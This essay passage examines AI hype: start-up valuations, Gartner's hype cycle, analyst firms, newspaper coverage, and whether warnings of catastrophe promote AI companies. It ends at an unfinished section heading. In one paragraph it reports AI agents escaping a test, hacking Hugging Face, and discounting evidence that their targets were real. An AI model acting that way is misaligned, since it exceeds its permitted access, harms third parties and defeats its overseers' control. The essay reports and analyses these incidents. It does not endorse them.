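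The evidence for start-ups is thinner because they have no daily share price. Sudarmaji (2026) found no funding premium for AI start-ups, while the law firm Fenwick has reported that they receive higher valuation multiples (the value investors put on a company divided by a figure such as its annual revenue).

These findings measure different things. Suppose two start-ups each have revenue of $5 million and raise $10 million, but investors value the AI company at $100 million and the other at $50 million. Their funding is the same, but the AI company's multiple (its valuation divided by its revenue) is 20 and the other's is 10. The AI company's founders benefit because they give up 10% of their company instead of 20%.

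Selection could also produce a higher multiple. Only start-ups that complete a deal receive a valuation, so the average leaves out those that promoted their AI and found no investor. AI start-ups may also be growing faster than others, in which case investors could be paying for growth rather than the label. The large share of venture capital that goes to AI companies does not show which explanation is right, since it may reflect the number of these companies and their need for computing power. Researchers would have to compare start-ups with similar revenue, growth and costs, including those that failed to raise money, and check whether the ones that claimed to use AI did better. That comparison would be difficult now that so many start-ups use the AI label.

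## Analysts, consultants and the press

Most people who pay for new technology do not test every claim about it themselves. A bank that wants new software may hear from dozens of sellers, but its managers have time to try only a few products. They often turn to consultants and industry analysts, who compare technologies and suppliers for a living, and they also read the newspapers.

In *Technological Hype and Disappointment* (2012), a study of hydrogen and fuel cells, Bakker and Budde distinguish between people who promote a technology and people who select among the promises. A founder looking for money is a promoter, and a fund manager or a company choosing a supplier is a selector. Promoters usually have one technology to offer and need it to succeed, whereas selectors can back several or wait. Analysts and journalists get much of their information from promoters but work mainly for selectors,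 who pay for their reports and articles.

### How Gartner draws the hype cycle

The best-known guide for selectors is the hype cycle, a chart from the American research and advisory company Gartner. Jackie Fenn drew the first one in 1995, her first year as an analyst there. According to Fenn and Raskino's *Mastering the Hype Cycle*, she had previously worked on speech recognition, interactive television and knowledge-based systems. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* reports that she had begun noticing new technologies moving through a similar cycle. Fenn told Pollock and Williams that the chart caught on because people understood its shape immediately, and that clients asked her at conferences whether she would update it. It became much better known after a colleague used it in 1999 to predict the end of the dot-com boom.

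The chart plots expectations against time, and its curve has five phases. An "innovation trigger", such as a breakthrough or a product launch, attracts attention. Expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations". When the technology fails to meet them, they drop into a "trough of disillusionment". On the "slope of enlightenment", people learn what the technology is good for, and it then reaches a "plateau of productivity". Gartner (2003) called this the "typical progression of an emerging technology".

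The curve combines two others. Fenn and Raskino attribute the rise and fall on the left to positive and then negative hype. The climb on the right is the S-shaped curve of a technology's performance, which improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

Analysts place technologies on the curve without a formula. They consider market forecasts, briefings from sellers, conversations with clients, press coverage and Google search trends, and one of them told Pollock and Williams that the final position is a "judgment call". Each dot on the chart can have a different analyst, who has to defend its position to colleagues. One analyst estimated that 50 or 60 people argue over a typical chart.

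Gartner's advice depends on how much risk a client is willing to take. An aggressive company might adopt a technology early to get ahead of its competitors, while a conservative one would usually wait until others have found its faults.

On Gartner's 2025 chart for AI, generative AI had entered the trough of disillusionment, while AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for a user, were at the peak. Reports of AI in use still kept rising that year in the company filings that Karasan counted. A technology can fall on Gartner's chart while more people are using it, because the chart plots what people expect.

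### Does the curve fit?

Companies act on Gartner's hype cycle charts. Steinert and Leifer, in *Scrutinizing Gartner's Hype Cycle Approach* (2010), noted the charts' influence on research decisions at large companies. One analyst described big US banks that based their innovation spending on hype cycles. It therefore matters whether technologies follow the curve.

Part of the problem is that the chart adds together two curves that measure different things. Expectations are opinions, while the performance of a speech recognition system, for example, might be the share of words it gets right. The combined curve has no unit, so an outsider cannot measure how high a technology should be on it.

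Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The Hype Cycle Model*, looked for the hype cycle's curve in Gartner's records and found inconsistencies. They suggested that researchers could study peaks, disappointments and recoveries without adopting the hype cycle. The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's main charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. Of more than 200 technologies, he found only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, that Gartner had identified early and that then moved along the curve roughly as expected. Gartner had also failed to identify most of the period's important technologies early.

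These results do not prove that most technologies depart from the curve, because Gartner removes many of them before anyone can see how they end up. One analyst said that Gartner now keeps a technology on the chart for at most three years, to make room for new ones. A technology that needs ten years to mature would therefore leave the chart before completing the curve.

Gartner's analysts also avoid moving a technology's dot back along the curve, which makes the curve look more accurate than it is. "We never go backwards," one analyst said, because moving a dot back would mean admitting a mistake. Gartner has broken this rule at least twice, moving cloud AI services and edge AI (which runs on local devices) forward in 2023 and back in 2024. But if analysts rarely move a dot back, nearly every technology will appear to progress, whatever happens in the market. Despite this habit, Dedehayir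 and Steinert found inconsistencies in Gartner's own records.

The curve also always rises to a plateau at the end, even when Gartner marks a technology as likely to become obsolete before it gets there. Howard Fosdick, who drew a similar graph with a "hype phase" before Fenn did, was more careful. He wrote that only technologies with a future would have the growth that all vendors promise.

News coverage measures attention independently of Gartner's judgment. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, counted articles about AI in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from 2010 to 2024. There were few until 2015. The number then rose to a peak in 2019, fell, and rose sharply in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT, whereas the hype cycle has a single peak. The coverage could still fit the curve if it is divided into two cycles, one for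 the image and speech recognition of the 2010s and one for generative AI. That division is reasonable, but people can make almost any history fit the curve if they choose the divisions afterwards.

The hype cycle is more useful as a warning than as a forecast. Early excitement often exceeds what a technology can do, and a manager who remembers this may avoid an expensive mistake. But the manager cannot use the curve to predict whether a technology in the trough will recover.

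### Juvo finds a category

In *After Hype*, Pollock and Williams argue that tools like Gartner's chart have helped turn hype into a managed business. They count more than 1,000 analyst firms in a market worth about $10 billion, more than half of which goes to Gartner, Forrester and IDC. Technology companies have responded by employing specialists in "analyst relations", about 10,000 worldwide, to prepare them for meetings with analysts. Pollock and Williams contrast this "tamed hype" with "hype in the wild", the unchecked claims of entrepreneurs such as Musk.

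Their main example is Juvo, a start-up that Steve Polsky launched in 2014. Many people in poorer countries have no credit history but do have a prepaid mobile phone. Juvo planned to apply machine learning to their top-up records to give them a "financial identity", which could help them get loans and other services. The company projected that this could add $250 billion to the world's economic output.

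When Juvo presented itself to analysts, they did not know how to classify it. It could have been a credit-scoring company, a supplier of financial software or a mobile analytics company, and an analyst who covered one of these fields might think it belonged in another. Juvo hired analyst relations experts, who helped it present its product as a new category, "Financial Identity as a Service". Analysts endorsed the category, *Forbes* published an article about it, and large financial companies, including Mastercard, began helping to build the market.

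The new label solved a problem, because buyers who rely on analysts may never hear of a product that no analyst covers. But choosing a label did not test whether phone records predict who will repay a loan, or whether $250 billion was realistic. Mastercard's involvement is better evidence, since a payments company can judge a financial product for itself, though it may also have wanted an early position in a new market.

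Analysts who advise investors on shares can have a similar influence on established companies. Benner and Beunza argue in *The Influence of Analysts on Innovation* that analysts both enable and constrain innovation in the companies they cover, partly because of the categories they use.

### What analysts correct

Analysts question what companies tell them. The research for *After Hype* included four weeks at an analyst relations agency in North America, with ten live briefings and recordings of seven more. Founders tended to treat a briefing like a pitch to investors and promised to change the world, which made the analysts suspicious. One analyst recalled a company that claimed 500 customers but had only 50 employees. The claim was easy to check because most of the company's customers were also clients of the analyst's firm.

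Another company told analysts that it had a "strategic partnership" with a technology giant, which helped it into an important ranking. The analysts asked people at the giant, who had never heard of it. After the analysts confronted the chief executive, the company spent the next few months building the relationship it had claimed, and it kept the benefit of the exaggeration while making it largely true. By a later briefing, it had secured a place in presentations at the giant's own event, and the analysts dropped the matter.

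Analysts could check these claims because both described the present. They cannot check a forecast for 2030 by calling a customer. They can ask for a timetable and judge whether the plan is plausible, but they face the same uncertainty as everyone else.

Analysts also make mistakes. Gartner's analysts missed the importance of the smartphone, and now use that mistake as a cautionary tale when they train new colleagues. Relying on analysts can also hurt companies that the analysts have not heard of. A British organization had chosen an Estonian start-up as its preferred supplier of customer management software. Nobody had found a fault in the software, but the organization dropped the start-up after an analyst reported that the company was not on a list of some 500 suppliers and that buying from it would be a risk.

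### What analysts gain

Analyst firms earn most of their money from buyers of technology, which gives them a good reason to be strict with sellers. A client that buys a bad product on their advice may not renew its subscription. One analyst remembered clients complaining that they had bought a technology early because of its position on the hype cycle, and then could not use it because progress had stalled.

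Analyst firms profit from uncertainty. Managers want advice when excitement about AI is high, and again when it fades and they have to decide what to keep. A firm that sells both forecasts and advice on how to respond to them can do well whether or not AI succeeds, as long as its clients remain unsure.

Sellers can also be clients of the analyst firms that judge them. Analysts are supposed to give little feedback during a briefing, because their firms sell feedback as a separate service. A seller that wants to know what an analyst thinks of it therefore has a reason to pay the analyst's firm. This does not show that paying sellers get better ratings. A researcher could test that by comparing the rankings of similar companies that do and do not pay.

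If the advice is wrong, the client bears most of the loss. Gartner states that its publications consist of opinions, "which should not be construed as statements of fact". The disclaimer is a sensible legal precaution for any forecaster, but it fits awkwardly with a chart that gives each technology an exact position.

Pollock and Williams show convincingly that this industry exists and that companies adapt their claims to suit it. They also suggest that managers now make decisions with the help of hype rather than in spite of it, but acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how far this is true. One test would be to compare technology purchases by companies that use analysts with those by similar companies that do not. Some hype also still reaches the public without passing through analysts. Musk did not have to satisfy an industry analyst before making his forecast to Fink, and Zuckerberg published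 his promise of superintelligence himself.

### AI in three American newspapers

Executives who bypass analysts may still have to deal with journalists, who can repeat, question or ignore their promises. Vicsek and colleagues examined how the same three newspapers wrote about AI between July 2021 and June 2022, the year before ChatGPT's release. They selected the 208 articles that discussed AI in the headline or first paragraph: 100 from the *Journal*, 60 from the *Times* and 48 from the *Post*. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, including whether it emphasized AI's benefits or drawbacks, whom it quoted, and whether it used language of hype or disappointment. The coders generally agreed with one another.

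Most articles contained neither hype nor disappointment, meaning complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier expectations. Disappointment was more common than hype. The *Times*, for example, called IBM's Watson a "sobering example" of hype and hubris. Where grand claims did appear, they often ran only a sentence or two and were connected to people developing the product. About 90% of the articles focused on what AI was doing at the time. Terms such as "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and only five articles mentioned fears of mass unemployment.

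Overall, 46% of the articles mainly emphasized benefits and 37% mainly emphasized costs. This lead came entirely from the *Journal*, where 58% mainly emphasized benefits and 27% costs. In the other two newspapers combined, 46% mainly emphasized costs and 34% benefits.

The tone differed even more according to whom the journalist had quoted.

| Sources in the article | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
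|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Vicsek and colleagues counted university researchers as having a stake if they were developing the product. This is sensible, because an academic who has spent years on a system may be as attached to it as a company that sells it.

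The subject of an article could explain both whom the journalist quoted and how favorable the article was, so the table does not show that the sources caused the tone. A journalist writing about a new medical tool will naturally call the people who made it, and one writing about police surveillance may call a civil rights group. But the newspapers also handled similar sources differently. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% in the *Times* mainly emphasized costs, compared with 7% in the *Journal*. When such articles were critical, the criticism came from the journalists themselves.

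### Industry-led but cautious

An earlier British study seems to suggest the opposite. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found that nearly 60% of articles about AI in the UK media were about the industry's products, announcements and initiatives, and that about a third of the sources came from industry. Critics have complained that such influence leads the press to play down the risks of AI.

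Both findings can be right, because one is mainly about who supplies the news and the other about how journalists present it. A newspaper can let companies decide which products it covers and still point out that those products don't work very well. The American articles also relied heavily on industry. Three-quarters quoted a company employee, and 80% quoted somebody with a stake in the product under discussion, but more than half mentioned AI's shortcomings.

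The British study dates from 2018, when coverage in the American newspapers was rising toward its first peak, while the American articles come from the dip that followed. The three newspapers are also more prestigious than most, and perhaps more critical, so their caution may not have been typical even then.

It may not have lasted, either. Bareis found plenty of dramatic material in the *Times* after ChatGPT came out, including talk of an arms race. Some studies of the wider press in that period found more emphasis on risks than before, but at least one found that positive coverage still dominated.

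Cautious coverage of AI can also be inaccurate. On June 29, 2022, the *Wall Street Journal* published "Tech Giants Pour Billions Into AI, but Hype Doesn't Always Match Reality". It reported researchers' warnings that some businesses were exaggerating what AI could do and that it was time to lower expectations. The warnings may have been fair to the products of the day, but readers who took them as a forecast would have been badly prepared for ChatGPT, which came out five months later.

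## Are warnings of catastrophe a form of promotion?

By September 2026, much of the news about AI concerned the danger that it would become too capable. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down* (Shultz, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger personally put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it act as people intend).

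Coxon insisted that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, answered that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement. Anthropic and OpenAI were both hoping to sell shares to the public in trillion-dollar offerings, and investors would want to know what their money was paying for.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in the essay *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021). It describes criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and presents them as dangers. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the term with a complaint by the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta tells investors that it is amazingly good at making people buy things, a claim Doctorow calls a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns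 that Meta can control people's minds is repeating its sales pitch.

In 2026 some writers used "criti-hype" in a different sense. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defines it as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology. Vinsel was accusing outside critics of being gullible, whereas Jones accuses people in the industry of advertising. Anyone making Vinsel's accusation has to trace the critic's facts back to a company's marketing, while anyone making Jones's needs evidence that the warning helps the company.

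Richard Seymour makes the case that it does in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Written out in steps, the argument is:

- A warning that AI could wipe out humanity implies that AI is, or soon will be, enormously powerful.
- Such a powerful technology would be enormously valuable.
- Investors give money to companies that they expect to own valuable technology.
- The warning therefore helps the companies that build AI.

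Seymour adds that the danger gives these companies a reason to keep going, because careful people have to build the technology before reckless people do. He does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and Serazio writes that such warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not". Seymour and Serazio's argument is about the effect of a warning, so evidence that the speaker is sincere does not refute it. Other critics do question motives. For example, Tenbarge (2026) describes a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic" in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*.

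### Does danger imply power?

In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist, and finds AI companies' warnings just as absurd. But the two cases differ in a way that might help a warning about AI to sell it. Catching fire only makes a truck worse, whereas an AI system that could seize control of the world's computers would have to be very good at planning and programming, which are abilities customers pay for. Only warnings about dangers that come from a system's competence, rather than from a defect, imply that the system is powerful.

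People can describe the same incident as a warning or as hype. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked the technology company Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar break-ins by their own models. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, compares the reports to cockroaches, since anyone who sees one should expect many more. Gebru and Bender (2026), in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, argue that the hacks were security failures. In their view, calling the software a "rogue model" makes the product sound superhuman and blames it for something the company did.

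They are right that the word "rogue" leaves out the people who set up the test. But poor security and a dangerous model can go together. Anthropic's own account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), described both. A misconfiguration had connected its models to the internet, and the models had discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Gebru and Bender also write that Anthropic disclosed its incidents proudly and Meta reluctantly. If such disclosures were good advertising, Meta's reluctance would be hard to explain. (Their article plays down AI's results in mathematics too, which later proofs have made much harder to do.)

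Seymour's deeper objection is that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat does. He thinks the warnings mistake a regular pattern in a system's behavior for a real cause. However, a faulty thermostat can overheat a house without having any goals. The danger from AI depends on what it does and whether people can stop it, so an argument about its inner life cannot settle how dangerous it is.

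A warning, like a promise, has to match its evidence. Jones complains that Coxon gave little detail about how AI would kill everyone. Hubinger presented 10% as a personal estimate, but nobody has a way to measure such a chance. Coxon also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", but Hubinger's estimate, offered in support, runs to about 2036.

### Does power attract money?

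At least once, a warning has helped a dangerous technology get funded. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, recounts that H. G. Wells imagined a world war fought with atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1933, and it encouraged him to continue his research and to warn that somebody had to develop an atomic bomb before the Nazis did. The US government later spent about $2 billion on building one. Szilard's warning promoted the technology, and the danger was real. So even if a warning about AI helps AI companies, that isn't evidence that the warning is false.

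A government at war may want a weapon because it is dangerous, but a private investor wants a profit, and a warning can raise or lower the profit an investor expects. The company in the earlier example had a 2% chance of becoming worth $1 trillion, which gave it an expected value of $20 billion. Suppose a warning persuades investors that the chance of building such powerful AI is 3%, which would raise the expected value to $30 billion. If the warning also persuades them that there is a one-in-three chance governments will ban the product, the expected value falls back to $20 billion. If they think a ban is more likely than that, the warning has made the company less valuable to them. Warning that AI is powerful therefore attracts investment only if investors' greater belief in AI raises the profit they expect by more than their fear of regulation, lawsuits and lost customers lowers it.

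Companies can also claim to have powerful technology without mentioning danger, as Zuckerberg did when he promised everyone superintelligence. Their advertisements rarely mention human extinction, apparently because companies don't think that mentioning it would attract customers. Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. Few of the promotional videos that Zhu and colleagues examined appealed to fear.

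Investors hear many boasts and discount them, but they may believe an admission of danger, because people seldom call their own product dangerous without a reason. A warning could therefore do more than a boast to convince them that the product is powerful. This works only as long as investors think the admission hurts the speaker. Once they see it as a sales technique, they have as much reason to discount it as they do a boast.

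### Why pessimistic stories spread

Audétat suggests that gloomy forecasts help to fund a technology because they attract attention. Scientists compete for grants, countries compete for technological leadership, and both compete for media coverage. Funders find promises more compelling when they are popular, whether people are enthusiastic or concerned. From the late 1990s, promoters of new technologies promised cures for cancer and longer lives, but when these futures came to seem too bright to be credible, stories about disruption did better.

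The main example is a 2013 study by two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who analyzed 702 occupations and estimated that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation. The number soon spread through newspapers, television and social media. In 2014 the Pew Research Center published expert predictions that new jobs would balance the losses, but these received little attention. Other researchers later examined about 200 reports on the future of work from 2013 to 2018 and found that two-thirds dated from the final two years of that period. By then the OECD had put the share of US jobs at risk at only 9%.

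The contrast between the two forecasts fits Audétat's theory. But 47% is also more memorable than a rough balance, and Audétat thinks this is the most likely reason the press ignored Pew. An equally precise optimistic number might have spread too. Audétat also writes that big technology companies were the main source of such forecasts, but the examples come from university researchers, a bank, a consultancy and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They could attract attention with a frightening forecast without having any AI to sell.

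According to Audétat, the excitement ended almost overnight in March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in Arizona and the Cambridge Analytica scandal showed how a political consultancy had misused Facebook data. The reaction to the accident suggests that danger doesn't always make technology more attractive. Like the burning truck, a car that hits a pedestrian is evidence that the technology is defective rather than powerful.

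### People with nothing to sell

The fear of intelligent machines is much older than the companies that now build them. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could do so repeatedly and would soon far surpass humans. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how later writers built on Good's idea. Neither Turing nor Good had an AI company to fund. Such fears can still be useful to a company, though, and Seymour points out that they were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015.

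Some people have left AI companies to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Coxon has less experience to draw on. Tenbarge writes that he had reportedly spent only about six weeks at Anthropic, or a few months at most, and Shultz wanted harder evidence of what he had seen there. These are good reasons to doubt how much he knows about the company, but they don't suggest that he was promoting it, since he gave up his job there. Former employees can keep shares they have already earned, though, so they may still have a financial interest in the company after they leave.

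Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), which urged safety-minded staff to quit. His appeal is particularly hard to see as marketing for the companies, because a company that loses its safety researchers will have trouble presenting itself as responsible.

Many researchers share some of the concern. Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers whose median answer was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Opinions vary widely. In the comments reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one expert thought the biggest risk was that people would rule out catastrophe, while another worried more about "evil corporations" than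 evil AI. The industry's opponents also disagree with one another. In *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which Jacobin published a week before Seymour's article, Garrison Lovely's view is that the existential risks are real and that managing them means confronting the industry's power.

So the warnings are not simply marketing. But Serazio and Seymour are concerned with the effects of the warnings, and independent warnings can promote AI too. A professor who says that AI could end civilization makes it sound as powerful as an executive does, and investors may find the professor easier to believe.

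### What warnings cost a company

Swoboda and colleagues note that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have typically played down the risks of their products. They had good reason to, because warnings invite regulation. Houser (2026) argues in *The Other AIs* that predictions of catastrophe help the industry raise money, but also reports that the alarm of September 2026 had more lawmakers talking seriously about rules. Congress had a bipartisan safety bill, though it had stalled, and states and cities had a flurry of proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders was calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Warnings may also put off customers. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes Anthropic as having scared the corporations that license its products.

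Regulation can also help a large company by imposing costs that smaller rivals cannot afford. Jones suspects AI companies of wanting this, and Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, thinks the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it. Whether they are right depends on which rules a company supports. A requirement for expensive safety tests might protect the leading companies, whereas a ban on superintelligence would hurt them most. If a company warned of extinction but supported only rules it already met, the suspicion would be reasonable.

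Companies can also offer to slow down. According to MIT Technology Review's *The AI industry has taken a doomer turn* (2026), Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow AI development. The article raised the question of whether they wanted to limit the risk or the damage to their reputations. Companies can support a joint slowdown without giving up much, because none has to act until the others do.

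Anthropic then slowed down on its own. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. These delays cost a company more than publishing an essay does, because it cannot sell a model it has not released.

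The delay will probably do little to slow AI as a whole, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its rivals have not stopped. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That small effect does not make the delay an empty gesture, because Anthropic could still fall six weeks behind its competitors. But the delay does not prove that Anthropic is sincere either, since a reputation for caution may be valuable to a company preparing to sell shares. It would be stronger evidence of sincerity if a rival took the lead during the delay and Anthropic still waited.

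### Do warnings raise money?

Many writers assert that warnings bring in investment, but hardly anyone has tried to measure the effect. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024), for example, says that talk of existential risk intensifies investment in the digital economy. Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that warnings increase investment and found none. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, as warnings became more common, but they suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT made people both more willing to invest in AI and more worried about it. This explanation is plausible, though one of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and that is a reason to check their argument. It also does not rule out an effect, because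 so few studies have tested for one.

A proper test of whether warnings attract investment would have to separate the effect of claiming that AI is dangerous from the effect of claiming that it is powerful. Researchers could give investors three versions of the same pitch for an AI company. A plain version would promise software that does office work. A bold version would add that later models will exceed human abilities, and an alarming version would also say that those models might cause a catastrophe. If investors offered more money after the alarming version than after the bold one, the warning itself would be attracting investment. If they offered the same, the warning would add nothing to the bold claim. If they offered less, the promotion argument would be wrong, at least for those investors.

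Share prices could provide evidence from real markets. Researchers could collect dated warnings and compare the abnormal returns of chipmakers and other listed AI companies after those warnings with their abnormal returns after optimistic forecasts of equally powerful AI. They would have to treat insiders' and outsiders' warnings separately. They would also need many cases, because a warning is rarely the only news that week and a single case can't show which news moved a share price. Shultz recounts that around the time of Coxon's resignation, Nvidia bought Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, Meta launched a personal AI agent, and AI helped produce a major mathematical result.

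### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Critics often combine the claim about money with the claim that warnings about the future distract from the harm AI is already doing. Seymour makes both claims, and so did *Nature* in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes the editorial as calling for "serious discussion about actual risks". Either claim could be true without the other.

Hoes and Gilardi tested for distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 3,000 people split evenly between Britain and the United States, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers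 had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in content but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings.

| Rating | February | May | June |
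|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After correction for the number of comparisons, only three of these changes are statistically significant: both increases in the top row and the 0.18 increase in February. The headlines therefore made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, without making them consistently less worried about present harms. Only the 0.42 drop in May supports the critics, but it narrowly missed significance, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. In every group of the June experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

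This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more concern about extinction leaves less for everything else. But participants can rate every harm highly, while legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes the similar point that the experiments don't show what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Five headlines are also a much weaker exposure than weeks of news about the end of the world.

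Evidence about governments comes mostly from examples. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one focused on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cite evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as warnings about extinction spread. They admit that some trade-offs are real. For example, a regulator worried about discrimination might require developers to remove biased material from training data, which might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

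All of this predates the alarm of September 2026. Researchers could now count the hearings, grants and enforcement actions that dealt with present harms in the months before and after Coxon's resignation, and compare the change with the one that followed the open letter of March 2023. If the counts fell both times, without a similar fall in attention to other technology issues, that would support the critics.

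## How promises decide what gets built

The most lasting effect of a promise about AI may be what people build because they believed it. A power station takes years to build and decades to earn back its cost, whereas a legislature can change the subject of its hearings within weeks.

### The promise-requirement cycle

In van Lente's promise-requirement cycle, a statement about the future becomes a list of tasks for engineers. Suppose some chemists promise that a new membrane will one day make seawater drinkable cheaply. At first, the promise commits nobody to anything. The cycle begins when a company or a ministry accepts the promise and gives the chemists money, time and some protection from demands for quick profits.

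The chemists then have to turn "cheap drinking water" into specific requirements. They might decide that the membrane must pass a certain number of liters an hour and last five years. Each requirement creates tasks, often for people who had no part in the promise, such as a manufacturer who has to design a stronger pump. After a few years the funders compare the results with the requirements. Good results make the chemists more credible, so they can promise more and ask for more money. After poor results they may get extra time, promise something smaller or lose their funding. Any new promise starts the process again.

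Once funders have accepted the promise, the chemists cannot drop it without explaining why they have not delivered. A rival method, such as better distillation, can lose even if it is just as good, because the money and many of the engineers are already committed to membranes.

The funders' check is also less objective than it sounds. Konrad, who studied how widely shared expectations guide innovation, found that people interpret a project's results using the same expectations the project is supposed to test. If the first membrane tears, a believer will say it needs more work, while a sceptic will say the idea is wrong.

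### From larger models to power lines

The most expensive example today starts with the promise that larger AI models, trained with more computing power, will lead to general intelligence. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found evidence for part of this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many language models of different sizes and measured how badly each one predicted the next word of a text. The error fell smoothly as computing power increased over a very wide range. In their formula, the error is proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05, so ten times as much computing power cuts the error by about 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much.

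The formula let managers estimate how much better a model would be before they paid for it, which made the promise unusually easy to turn into a requirement. But the formula describes errors in predicting words, and nobody had a similar one for general intelligence, so that part of the promise went well beyond the evidence.

Developers have since changed how they use computing power, but they have still wanted more of it. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their own model beat one four times its size that was trained with the same computing power. From 2024, developers also got better answers by letting models reason for longer before replying, which uses computing power every time somebody asks a question.

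In September 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a plan with Nvidia for data centers drawing at least 10 gigawatts, "on the path to deploying superintelligence". In August 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced that OpenAI would rent a campus in Pike County, Ohio, for 20 years, with 8 gigawatts for computing equipment. To power the campus, the developer, SB Energy, and the Japanese investment company SoftBank will build at least 10 gigawatts of new generation. They will also invest at least $4.2 billion in the regional grid to deliver the electricity. An engineer with no opinion about superintelligence may therefore design a substation in southern Ohio to meet a requirement that began as a promise of it.

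The campus leaves OpenAI free to pursue more than one kind of AI. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said it could be upgraded with each new generation of chips, and OpenAI could use it for any new method that runs on those chips. But the campus favors methods that need enormous computing power, and with limited exceptions it will contain only Nvidia's equipment. It doesn't help a researcher whose method needs a different kind of chip or hardly any computing power.

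Nvidia has reserved a great deal of its suppliers' output too. Nvidia (2026) reported that its supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter ending July 26, 2026, mainly for memory and manufacturing facilities. A small company with an unusual chip design may have to compete for the same memory and factories. But orders this large also give suppliers a reason to expand, so the shortage could ease later.

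### What Nvidia promised OpenAI and what it paid

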